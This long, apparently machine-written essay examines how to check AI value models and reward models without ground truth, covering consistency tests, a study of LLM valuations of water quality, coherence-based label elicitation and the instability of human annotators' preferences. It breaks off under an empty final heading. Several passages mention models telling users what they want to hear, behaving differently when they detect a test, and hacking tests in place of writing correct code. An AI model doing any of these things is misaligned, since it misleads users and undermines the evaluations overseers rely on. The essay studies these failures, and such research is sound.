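The researchers tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that no human can beat or reliably correct. If a position has no pawns and neither king can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. But in 0.6 per cent of 200,000 such positions, rotation changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In one case, the player's estimated winning chances changed by 69 per cent. Even a beginner can see that at least one of those two evaluations must be badly wrong. An algorithm that searched for serious failures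 found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

A test closer to human values used the criminal records of 1,560 suspects. Fluri and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3.5-turbo whether each suspect should get bail, then asked again with the record made better or worse. People disagree about who should get bail, but hardly anyone thinks an extra crime should help a suspect get it. In 78 cases, however, the model refused bail to a suspect and granted it to an otherwise identical suspect with a worse record.

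Similar reasoning can set an upper limit on how accurate a group of models could be. Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 30 of them. Exactly one model is right about each of the 30, so they cannot both score above 85. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) develops this kind of logic and argues that without ground truth a tester can establish only consistency. Its method applies only to factual questions with a fixed list of possible answers.

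Researchers can measure whether consistency is a sign of accuracy where the right answers eventually become known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues did this for predictions of real events in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They measured inconsistency by how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives the Republicans and the Democrats each a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, the gambler can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, which pays a dollar if that party wins. He collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

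On average, the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, but the correlation depended heavily on the test. For a test of conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and later forecasting error was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the simplest test, whether the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Some of the positive correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, it did better on the tests they had adjusted for, but its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. They also point out that a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything would pass several of the tests.

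### What economists do without a market price

Predictions about chess games and elections can be checked against the results, but no result will ever show what a clean river is worth. Economists still have to value such things when they advise on public spending. In stated-preference surveys, they ask people how they would vote on a policy that would cost them money, and they have spent decades working out when to trust the answers. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies the economists' methods to language models.

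| Concept | What it requires of a model | How the water-quality study tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | It is answering the question the tester meant to ask, not recalling a published result | Used a published survey's wording but withheld the name of its water-quality scale |
| Theoretical validity | Its answers change with what should matter, in the right direction, and with nothing else | Varied price, scope and income |
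| Convergent validity | Different ways of measuring the same thing agree | Compared estimates, question formats and human valuations |
| Criterion validity | What it says matches what it does | Did not test this, since a model never pays |
| Reliability | It gives the same answer across repeats and versions | Asked each question ten times |

Economists also ask whether a survey rewards honest answers and whether respondents believe it will have consequences. The corresponding worries for a language model are that it gives users the answers they want to hear, or behaves differently when it detects a test. Alexander and Kling did not test for either problem.

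The tests are stronger because each model had to advise a household instead of answering as if it were one. A person who would pay less for more clean water may just be confused by a long survey, and economists do not usually conclude that her values are wrong. But an adviser who recommends paying less for a policy that delivers strictly more has made a mistake.

### The water-quality study

The survey came from earlier research on households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. Alexander and Kling gave it to three Claude models and three GPT models. Each model had to advise a family of four on whether to vote for a policy that would improve water quality in return for an annual tax lasting five years.

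The nine policies combined three improvements with three places. One improvement improved all water by one level on a scale from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded). Another brought all water up to at least Level 3, and the third to at least Level 2. The places were the family's own watershed (the land that drains into its local waters), a watershed of the same size elsewhere, and a region about 25 times larger that included the family's watershed. With ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000, three household incomes, ten repeats and six models, this produced 16,200 votes, only two of them unreadable. The researchers defined a model's valuation of a policy as the lowest tax at which fewer than half its votes were yes.

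The most basic test is whether support falls as the price rises. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, even when a family earning $75,000 would have to pay $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 per cent of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price for the distant watershed but approved almost any price for the family's own watershed. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, clearly became less willing as the tax rose. At $3,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8 per cent of the time.

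The scope tests check whether a model values a policy more when it delivers more. Bringing all water up to Level 2 achieves everything that bringing it up to Level 3 does, so it should be worth at least as much. Only one comparison reversed this order, for Haiku at the lowest income, and chance could explain it. In all 33 usable comparisons, the models also valued their client's own watershed above the distant one. The whole region contains the client's watershed, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region at less than that watershed in five of eight usable comparisons. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that the researchers could score.

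In the income test's 69 comparisons, no model's valuation of a policy fell when the family was richer. The test was fairly easy to pass, because many valuations for the richest family were above the survey's $3,000 limit and so looked the same.

Sonnet 5 and Terra therefore passed every scored test of theoretical validity. Alexander and Kling then compared the models' valuations with those of the people who took the original survey. These figures, in dollars a year, are estimates from curves fitted to the votes at an income of $75,000, about the human average.

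| Improvement and place | People | Sonnet 5 | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up one level, own watershed | 316 | 1,155 | 1,623 |
| Up one level, whole region | 300 | 1,463 | 2,066 |
| At least Level 3, own watershed | 217 | 1,220 | 1,184 |
| At least Level 3, whole region | 207 | 1,058 | 1,747 |
| At least Level 2, own watershed | 492 | 1,808 | 3,156 |
| At least Level 2, whole region | 463 | 1,753 | 3,156 |

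Terra's two highest figures are extrapolations, because the survey stopped at $3,000. Across all nine policies, Sonnet 5's valuations averaged about four times the human ones, and Terra's about six times.

The tests missed this because they check only which way a valuation moves. If someone multiplies a consistent set of valuations by four, support still falls as the price rises, larger improvements are still worth more than smaller ones, and richer families still pay more. The models' valuations also responded too strongly to income by human standards. Between $35,000 and $75,000, they rose at least in proportion to income, while people's usually rise much less. The income test can't detect this difference because it requires only that valuations rise with income.

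The human figures are not ground truth either. They are averages over watersheds of different sizes, in 2021 dollars, and they come from people who may not have thought hard about rivers before. Inflation since 2021 explains only a little of the gap. The models' figures may reflect benefits that people overlooked, or they may come from a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income reduced for distance, which would pass all the tests without weighing the policy. A general tendency to vote yes could also have raised the models' figures, and the researchers have not yet swapped the order of the two options to rule this out.

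The answers depended heavily on how the question was asked, at least for the older models. When the researchers asked Haiku for the highest tax worth paying, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650, although it had approved $3,000 every time when asked a yes-or-no question about a poorer family. Letting Haiku reason before naming a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8. A tester using only one format would miss this failure of convergent validity.

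### Short answers and long ones

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) looked for the same problem in models' moral preferences. They studied small models from five families, before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer. In the short format, a model chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether Emma should tell people about her health condition. Telling them might express honesty and courage, while keeping it private might express independence. In the long format, the model gave 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it most preferred. From each format, the researchers estimated how strongly the model favoured each of 301 values.

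The estimates from short and long answers were only weakly correlated. Answers with 5 arguments also agreed poorly with longer ones, though those with 10 and 20 arguments agreed better. Alignment training modestly improved consistency overall, but not reliably between long answers of different lengths. The models were even less consistent on public controversies such as crime and automation.

Some of this mismatch may come from the measurement. Nair and Wang inferred preferences from choices in one format and from the order of arguments in the other, and a small model might order its arguments badly whatever its preferences were. The models had at most about ten billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's largest ones. But many tests of models' values consist of short questions, and people often use the same models to write long answers, so a developer should test the format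 that people will use.

### Turning a ranking upside down

A value model could pass all of these tests in every format and still have preferences exactly opposite to what people want. For example, if it ranks flat A above flat B, B above flat C, and A above C, its ranking is transitive. Reversing every preference produces a ranking that is also transitive.

The same is true of rewording a question, repeating it or changing the order of the options. A model that always gives the opposite of the right answer will pass these tests. The person in the earlier example gave quiet a weight of 2 and light a weight of 1. A model with weights of −2 and −1 would recommend the darkest, noisiest flat available and still pass every test of logic alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse commuter raises the same problem for inferring values from behaviour.

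Testing whether a model values more of a good thing more highly would catch the reversal. The reversed model prefers a flat that scores 1 for both quiet and light to one that scores 3 for both, so it fails. But the tester has to assume that quiet and light are good. A tester who thought they were bad would fail the faithful model and pass the reversed one. The scope tests in the water study depend on a similar assumption, that cleaner water is better. Hardly anyone would dispute this, but it is still a value judgment made by people.

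A few assumptions like this are well worth making because they rule out some of the worst models and have almost no downside. They are much less useful for checking trade-offs because, as with flats C and D, any model with two positive weights will pass.

Answers can be logically consistent and still often be wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which five people guessed which of two blog posts was written by a man. Their answers never contradicted one another logically, but they were right only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

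### Can coherence supply the answers?

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to recover correct answers from consistency. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed that truth has consistency properties that few other features inside a language model share. Its method, contrast-consistent search, searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that assigns probabilities adding up to 100 per cent to a statement and its negation.

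Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this requirement does not single out truth. For any sorting of the questions into two groups, some pattern could in principle match it and meet the requirement perfectly. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, the method often sorted the reviews by the added word instead of by whether the reviewer liked the film. Even a successful search does not identify which of the two groups is the true one, and researchers determine that by comparing the groups with answers they already have.

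Wen and colleagues added a further requirement in a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. A language model labels a set of examples without any human labels to learn from. The algorithm looks for labels that do not contradict one another and are mutually predictable, which means that the model could guess each label from all the others. It tries to maximise

U = αP − I,

where P measures how predictable the labels are (it is the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities), I counts the contradictions, and α determines how much predictability matters. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely in view of the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. Early on, it sometimes also keeps a change that lowers U, so that it does not get stuck with a poor set of labels.

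An example from the paper shows what each requirement contributes. It has four claims about which of two things is more harmless:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking the tests for a program is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests.

Exactly one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Sets that apply one idea throughout are more predictable, so honesty should get the same label as correct code, and lying the same label as hacking. That leaves two sets, one the reverse of the other. The model chooses the right one because it has already learned from human writing what "harmless" means.

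This works surprisingly well. The researchers compared Llama models trained on the labels with the same models trained on correct answers or, for helpfulness and harmlessness, on individual annotators' choices.

| Task | Trained on coherent labels | Trained on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise correct maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognise true answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
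| Choose the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% (individual annotators) |
| Guess which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The third task is closest to values, and its answer key was the majority verdict of four people. A model trained on the coherent labels predicted this majority better than one trained on individual annotators' choices. The team also used the method to build a reward model from 5,000 comparisons, then used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and code. The scores came from another of the company's reward models, so they aren't an independent check on the assistant's values.

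The method failed when the researchers invented an arbitrary preference. They constructed pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better, then asked the model to pick the better poem without telling it this rule. It did no better than chance. There are many coherent ideas of good poetry, and the model had no information about which one the researchers wanted.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that explains both results. It argues that the model already has information about the right answers from its original training on text. Searching for coherence brings out that information, and it should work when the model's starting expectations are close to how the right answers are distributed. The method therefore depends on people more than it seems to. It may avoid one tired annotator's mistakes, but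 it can't be expected to correct a prejudice found in most of what people have written.

A set of labels may also be coherent but answer a different question from the one asked. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods related to Internal Coherence Maximization, including one that needs less compute and had produced labels about as accurate. The task was to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, apparently because political leaning was more salient to the models.

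The same researchers mixed maths problems with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method should be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics. They scored methods on a scale where 50 per cent means equal confidence in both and a higher score means more confidence in the maths. No method that worked without labels for these tasks reached 60 per cent. The researchers admit that the mixture was artificial, but a tester who took confident, coherent answers as evidence that a moral question had a right answer would often be misled.

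For the hospital with the kidney model, coherence might recover what people generally write about fairness in medicine, but someone has to ask local people to find out whether they care unusually strongly about patients' dependents.

### When values conflict

Fluri and colleagues could conclude that a contradiction reveals an error because they assumed a right answer exists, even when nobody knows it. That assumption is safe for chess positions, but less safe for the preferences of a person who has seen a quiet flat and a bright one and thinks neither is better.

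Suppose the landlord of the light flat takes £5 off the monthly rent. She prefers the light flat at the new rent to the same flat at the old rent, but she still does not think it better than the quiet one. If she had meant that the two flats were exactly equal, she would now be contradicting herself, because any improvement to one would make it better than the other. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options, where neither is better and the two are not equally good. A reward model cannot represent such a judgment, because one score is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. A tester who insists that everything must fit on a single scale may be mistaken.

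Many consistency tests assume that the difference between two versions of a question shouldn't affect the answer. A hospital might write that a patient "drank heavily" or had "alcohol dependence". The medical facts could be the same, but the first description suggests blame and the second suggests illness. If a model ranks the patient differently in the two cases, the tester has to make a moral judgment about whether the implied blame or illness should affect the ranking.

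How a model should handle a person's contradictions also depends on its purpose. A model used to predict which flat a particular woman will choose should reproduce her contradictions, because removing them would make its predictions worse, but a model used to advise her should point them out.

Contradictions become more serious when a system acts on them. Suppose it prefers flat A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £10 for each swap it prefers. A trader could sell it three swaps in turn and make £30, leaving it with the flat it started with. This is a good reason not to let a system act on circular preferences, even if each looks defensible, but it doesn't justify forcing every pair of options onto one scale. The woman with the two flats can protect herself by refusing any swap that would leave her with something worse than an option she has already given up.

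The bail cases remain clear failures on any of these views. The two suspects differ only in that one has a worse record, and nobody defends a value that would count this in a suspect's favour. If a tester can't say why a difference should be irrelevant, a contradiction is a reason to ask people about the case before marking the model down.

### Agreement between references

Since every reference has weaknesses, a tester might use several and see whether they agree. This helps more when the references go wrong for different reasons. Suppose each of two tests wrongly passes one bad model in five. If their errors are independent, only one bad model in 25 will pass both, but if they make the same mistakes, one in five still will. When a hospital's ethics committee both writes the rules for allocating kidneys and judges the test cases, agreement between the two references is weak evidence that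 a model is right.

Consistency tests are useful alongside human judgment because the two miss different errors. People can recognise an absurdly high valuation, which a test of whether valuations move in the right direction cannot do. A consistency test can catch a contradiction spread over thousands of answers that no person would read together. The water study scored the same models in both ways. Sonnet 5 and Terra would have looked excellent on the consistency tests alone, but comparison with human valuations showed that their figures were high. That comparison would not have revealed that the two models handled price and scope much better than the older ones.

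The study also shows how two references can conflict. In the table of valuations, the human average for all three improvements is slightly lower for the whole region than for the family's own watershed. Each gap is small enough to be chance, but people clearly did not value the region much more than their own watershed, even though the region is 25 times larger. A model that reproduced the human averages exactly would fail the scope test, because it would value the whole region at less than one of its parts.

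For an adviser, the scope test seems the better guide on this point, because the larger policy includes everything in the smaller one. But this doesn't show that the models' valuations are better overall. Raising the human figure for the region from $300 to either $316 or $1,463, Sonnet 5's figure, would remove the contradiction.

One way to choose between those figures is to show people their own conflicting answers and let them decide what to change. This is similar to Rawls's reflective equilibrium, which Qiu and colleagues also connect to the search for coherence. A family that sees it has offered $316 for its own watershed and $300 for the whole region might raise the second figure or lower the first. A tester could then compare the model with the revised figures. Consistency would limit which pairs the family could settle on, but the family would still have to decide how much cleaner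 rivers were worth to it.

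## Do people's answers report values they already hold?

Suppose the family that offered $316 for cleaner water in its own watershed, but only $300 for the whole region, raises its regional offer to $400. Perhaps the region was worth $400 to the family all along and the $300 offer was a mistake. Or perhaps the family had never put a value on the region until an economist asked, and picked $400 because it needed a figure above $316.

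Most researchers in value learning assume something like the first account. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person has a score for each option, and their answers vary because they act on those scores imperfectly. Any one answer may therefore be misleading, but the scores already exist, and enough answers will reveal them.

The rival view is that many answers don't report values people already hold. Some are constructed preferences, which people form while answering. Others are non-attitudes, which come from people who have no opinion on the question. A tester can improve the reference by collecting more answers if they report existing values, but if people construct their answers, the reference partly reflects how the tester asked.

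### Why psychologists came to doubt survey answers

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people may have "little or no direct introspective access" to the thinking behind their judgments. In its best-known experiment, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Psychologists still argue about how general this finding is. It also concerns people's reasons more than their preferences, since someone can like a song without knowing why. But it means that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that an answer came from a value.

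Political scientists had a more basic worry, that people might have no opinion to explain. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues their answers changed so much that they looked almost random. If people had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have differed more than answers two years apart, but they differed about equally. Converse concluded that some people held firm opinions and many others answered only to oblige the interviewer. He later called these answers non-attitudes.

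Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions would produce the same pattern even if everyone had a settled opinion, because people would read the question slightly differently each time. When he corrected for this error, opinions looked very stable. On this view, answers do report opinions people already hold, but vague questions measure them inaccurately. In *Belief systems today*, Kinder (2006) accepted that non-attitudes matter but thought researchers should give at least as much attention to attitudes that people hold with conviction.

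In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that many people who choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one still put a higher price on the unlikely one. Random error cannot explain this pattern. Collecting more answers does not resolve it either, because more choices make a tester surer that people prefer the likely prize, while more prices make her surer of the opposite. The pattern led Slovic to write about "the construction of preference" in 1995.

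John Zaller, another political scientist, took a position between the two views in 1992. He thought that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. This seems to describe the kidney cases well. A panel member may have cared for years about how long patients wait and about who depends on them, but she has probably never had to decide how many years of waiting equal one elderly dependent. Her answer draws on values she already holds, but a tester most needs to know how she trades them off, and she may work that out on the spot.

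### Asking the same question ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change their answers about kidney patients. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and asked them to take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session (twice per session in the second study), with the patients and their features in new positions. The results cover the 19 people in the first study and the 52 in the second who answered at least half the questions.

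A person's stability on a pair is the share of occasions on which they chose whichever patient they chose more often. It can't fall below 50 per cent. These are the results of the second study:

| Repeated pair | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Clear 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Clear 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
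| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In the second controversial pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent and has waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three. They also differ in weight and in how many hours they could work. The average person departed from their usual choice about one time in seven. In the first study, only one pair divided people enough to count as controversial, and the rate for that pair was about one in ten. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent across both studies. Individuals varied widely, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

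Carelessness explains little of this. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. They were also slower when they departed from their usual choice, taking 13.7 seconds on average on the pair just described, compared with 9.1 when they chose as usual. The number of features on which the patients differed did not explain much either.

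How close the two patients were in a person's view explained more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were more stable when their scores for the two patients were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. Some of that correlation may be an artifact, because the repeated answers were also used to estimate the weights. But the thermometer view and Zaller's account both predict such a link. An imperfect thermometer will often put two nearly equal temperatures in the wrong order, and a passing thought can tip a close decision but not an easy one. A third possibility is that people were indifferent between the two patients and picked either one. Their way of deciding would then be perfectly stable, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that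 the patients themselves would not be indifferent.

The researchers also trained a statistical model on each session separately and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person on different days agreed 80 per cent of the time, and models of different people agreed 73 per cent of the time. The true gap is probably larger than seven points, because each single-session model learned from only 60 answers, while the models of different people used all their sessions. Even for an imaginary participant who followed one fixed rule, models of separate sessions agreed only 89 per cent of the time.

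The participants were mostly Americans with no stake in the outcome, and doctors or patients might give more consistent answers. There is less evidence about the judgments that developers collect for chat assistants, but it suggests that these are less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of AI responses again after three days and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. They did so 74 per cent of the time when they had first called one response "much better", and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better".

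Reading behaviour may help a tester spot doubtful answers. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked annotators' mouse movements over blurred text as they compared 1,000 pairs of responses. Annotators agreed less with one another on pairs that took longer to read, and more when they had gone back to reread a response. These results measure differences between people rather than changes in one person's answers, but they fit the finding that slow answers are often close calls.

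People's answers are steady on easy pairs like flats C and D but waver on trade-offs like A and B, where testers need them most.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In a study of choice blindness, the experimenter secretly replaces a person's choice with the option they rejected and checks whether they notice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with the kind of task annotators do for RLHF. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After ten of their choices, Wu showed them a single response on a new page, told them it was the one they had selected, and asked for their reasons. In four of those ten cases, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

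Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9 per cent), and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One participant had chosen a response explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of an association with Venus. The participant then praised the swapped response, which described Lucifer as a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

This is only indirect evidence about whether people had a preference in the first place. The swap came after the choice, so a participant could have had a good reason for choosing and then forgotten which text was which. Forgetting was easy because the page had no label and did not show the other response. People may also trust a website to remember what they clicked. Wu adds that 50 participants is a small sample, and that annotators don't normally have to write reasons, which could make them more or less likely to notice a swap. The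 91 per cent figure is also not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because nobody swaps the responses in ordinary annotation.

The written reasons are some evidence that participants' choices reflected real preferences. In 34.5 per cent of the swapped trials, the participant didn't report a swap but gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen. In 21 per cent the reasons fitted the swapped response, and in 35.5 per cent they were too vague to tell. Language models did most of this sorting, with checks by hand. Some participants apparently still preferred their original choice but hadn't noticed that it was no longer on the screen. A tester who asks people to justify their verdicts should therefore show them both options again, and ask them to choose again, before relying on the justification.

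Using language models as annotators doesn't avoid the problem. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen the response they had in fact rejected. When their earlier reasoning was still in view, nine accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time. But when the first answer contained only the choice, four of the fifteen became much easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. When Wu instead named the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the typical model abandoned its choice about 91 per cent of the time.

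### Wrong labels that accuracy does not reveal

Training a value model on some answers that do not reflect anyone's preferences may lower its test accuracy only slightly. Wu reversed some of the labels in a public set of 160,800 comparisons, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on comparisons with the original labels. The smaller of two models lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with 10 per cent of the training labels reversed, and 4.5 points with 30 per cent reversed. But the average gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected responses had already halved with about 16 per cent reversed. For the larger model, the gap halved at about 33 per cent.

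The arithmetic of the Bradley-Terry model explains the difference. Suppose annotators prefer one answer to another 90 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If someone reverses 30 per cent of the labels at random, the preferred answer wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 per cent of the time, and the best-fitting gap falls to about 0.7. The preferred answer still scores higher, so a test of only which answer scores higher will show no change.

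With unlimited data this would do little harm, because the gaps can shrink without changing the ranking. With limited data, chance and irrelevant features can more easily outweigh a small gap. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30 per cent of the labels were wrong. Even with 10 per cent wrong, the model ranked 11 per cent of the test pairs the other way round. Some of these reversals probably came from ordinary variation between training runs. Accuracy barely changed because the reversals corrected about as many mistakes as they introduced.

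It also matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu connects this to people's uncertainty about close pairs. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because Wu reversed every close pair, whereas uncertain annotators would get some of them right. But Wu also knew which labels had changed and could test against the originals. Developers lack that advantage, because their held-back labels come from the same uncertain annotators as the training data.

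### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides annotators' responses into four kinds. It recommends that developers exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, interpret constructed preferences with caution, fix the task where it produced a measurement artefact, and train on genuine preferences.

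To see which kinds occur, they searched the PRISM dataset for people who had rated the same AI reply to the same message at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and classified them by hand.

| Kind of response | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A routine reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 |
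| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | 1 |

This table can't show how often answers about values are empty, because the sample contains only inconsistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues called a response a non-attitude when they could not think of a preference that would explain it, and they acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases concerned ethical or political questions, and they classified none of those as non-attitudes.

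Their evidence about harm is more relevant. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points about one time in six.

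Ghafouri and colleagues also report that if developers left out the more inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful would flip for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the others.

The 18.6 per cent comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew panels of five annotators. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 requests, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. If the base is all 150 requests in PluriHarms, 17 is about 11 per cent, and the reported figure is close to the share for both counts combined, 28. Removing half the annotators at random would also change some verdicts, so the useful figure is how many more change when the less consistent half is removed.

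A more serious problem is that PluriHarms may count people as inconsistent when they are drawing distinctions. It does not repeat questions, so it measures how widely a person's ratings vary within a topic, such as privacy, compared with random selections of the same person's ratings. Suppose one annotator gives 20 to a request for a former teacher's office address and 90 to a request for help tracking an ex-partner's phone, while another gives them 85 and 95. The first has the wider spread and may count as less consistent, though she may be drawing a distinction that the second ignores. Filtering by this measure could remove careful people who think many requests are harmless.

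Excluding the inconsistent group could also remove noise, which alone might explain why that group looked more permissive. Someone who answers at random on a scale from 0 to 100 will average about 50. If most of the requests are clearly harmful, random answers will pull the average down, and leaving them out will bring it closer to what people think.

The two explanations imply opposite policies, and the published figures don't settle which is right. A tester could find out by asking the excluded annotators to rate the same requests several more times. If a person's ratings of a request stay near 30, she holds a milder view, and removing her changes whose values the answer key contains. If her ratings vary widely, such as 10, 90 and 50, removing her probably improves the key. Age, income, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues examined hardly predicted inconsistency, so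 filtering is unlikely to exclude one demographic group. It could still exclude one opinion, and whether a reference should preserve such differences is a separate question. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

### What averaging can repair

Defenders of the thermometer view have a good reply to much of this. Answers to clear questions are almost perfectly stable, as Boerstler and colleagues found, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that many comparisons for RLHF involve plain differences in quality. Where people waver, a tester can ask several times and take the majority. If a panel member chooses patient A 75 per cent of the time, a single answer will misrepresent her usual choice one time in four. The majority of five independent answers will do so about 10 per cent of the time, and the majority of eleven about 3 per cent. (Independence is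 hard to achieve, because people remember what they said.)

A 75 per cent choice rate can also measure the strength of a preference. In the Bradley-Terry model it corresponds to a score gap of 1.1, a weak preference for patient A. A tester should then check whether the value model gives A a similar advantage, rather than count every choice of patient B as an error. Thinking in rates also makes the retest figures less alarming. Two answers from someone who picks their favourite 80 per cent of the time will match only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), which is the overall figure in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A value model that always predicted the favourite would match that person's answers 80 per cent of the time, more often than the answers match each other.

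Ghafouri and colleagues accept that treating a 75 per cent rate as a weak preference is often right, but object that the same rate can arise in other ways. Someone who always picks the patient on the left will choose patient A 75 per cent of the time if A is on the left in three-quarters of the questions. Randomising the positions would bring that person's rate down to 50 per cent, but someone who is torn, indifferent or has no opinion would also choose A about half the time. Offering "I don't know" as an answer helps separate these cases, and in ordinary surveys it changes the results a great deal.

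Averaging removes errors that are equally likely to go either way, such as slips, moods and passing thoughts, but not errors that push every answer in the same direction. Suppose a panel member chooses patient A 75 per cent of the time when A's file says he had "alcohol dependence", and 40 per cent of the time when it says he "drank heavily". A thousand answers to either version would give a precise figure and a clear majority, but the two majorities would be opposite. Combining the versions doesn't settle which answer is right, because the result depends on the mix someone chooses. An equal mix gives A 57.5 per cent, but if four-fifths of the files say "drank heavily", A falls to 47 per cent and loses. Averaging over many people has the same limit if they all read the same file.

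Repeating a question doesn't reveal a misunderstanding either. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may still repeat their own answers every time. The tester has to ask them what they thought the word meant.

So the thermometer view seems right about clear cases and about much of the wavering on close ones, but it fails where people's answers depend on the wording. A tester can tell these cases apart by repeating the question and also varying details that should not matter, such as how it is worded. If the answers scatter in the same way under every wording, she can average them. If they change with the wording, she has to decide which wording is fair, and collecting more of the same answers will not help her decide.

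### What each reference needs from people's answers

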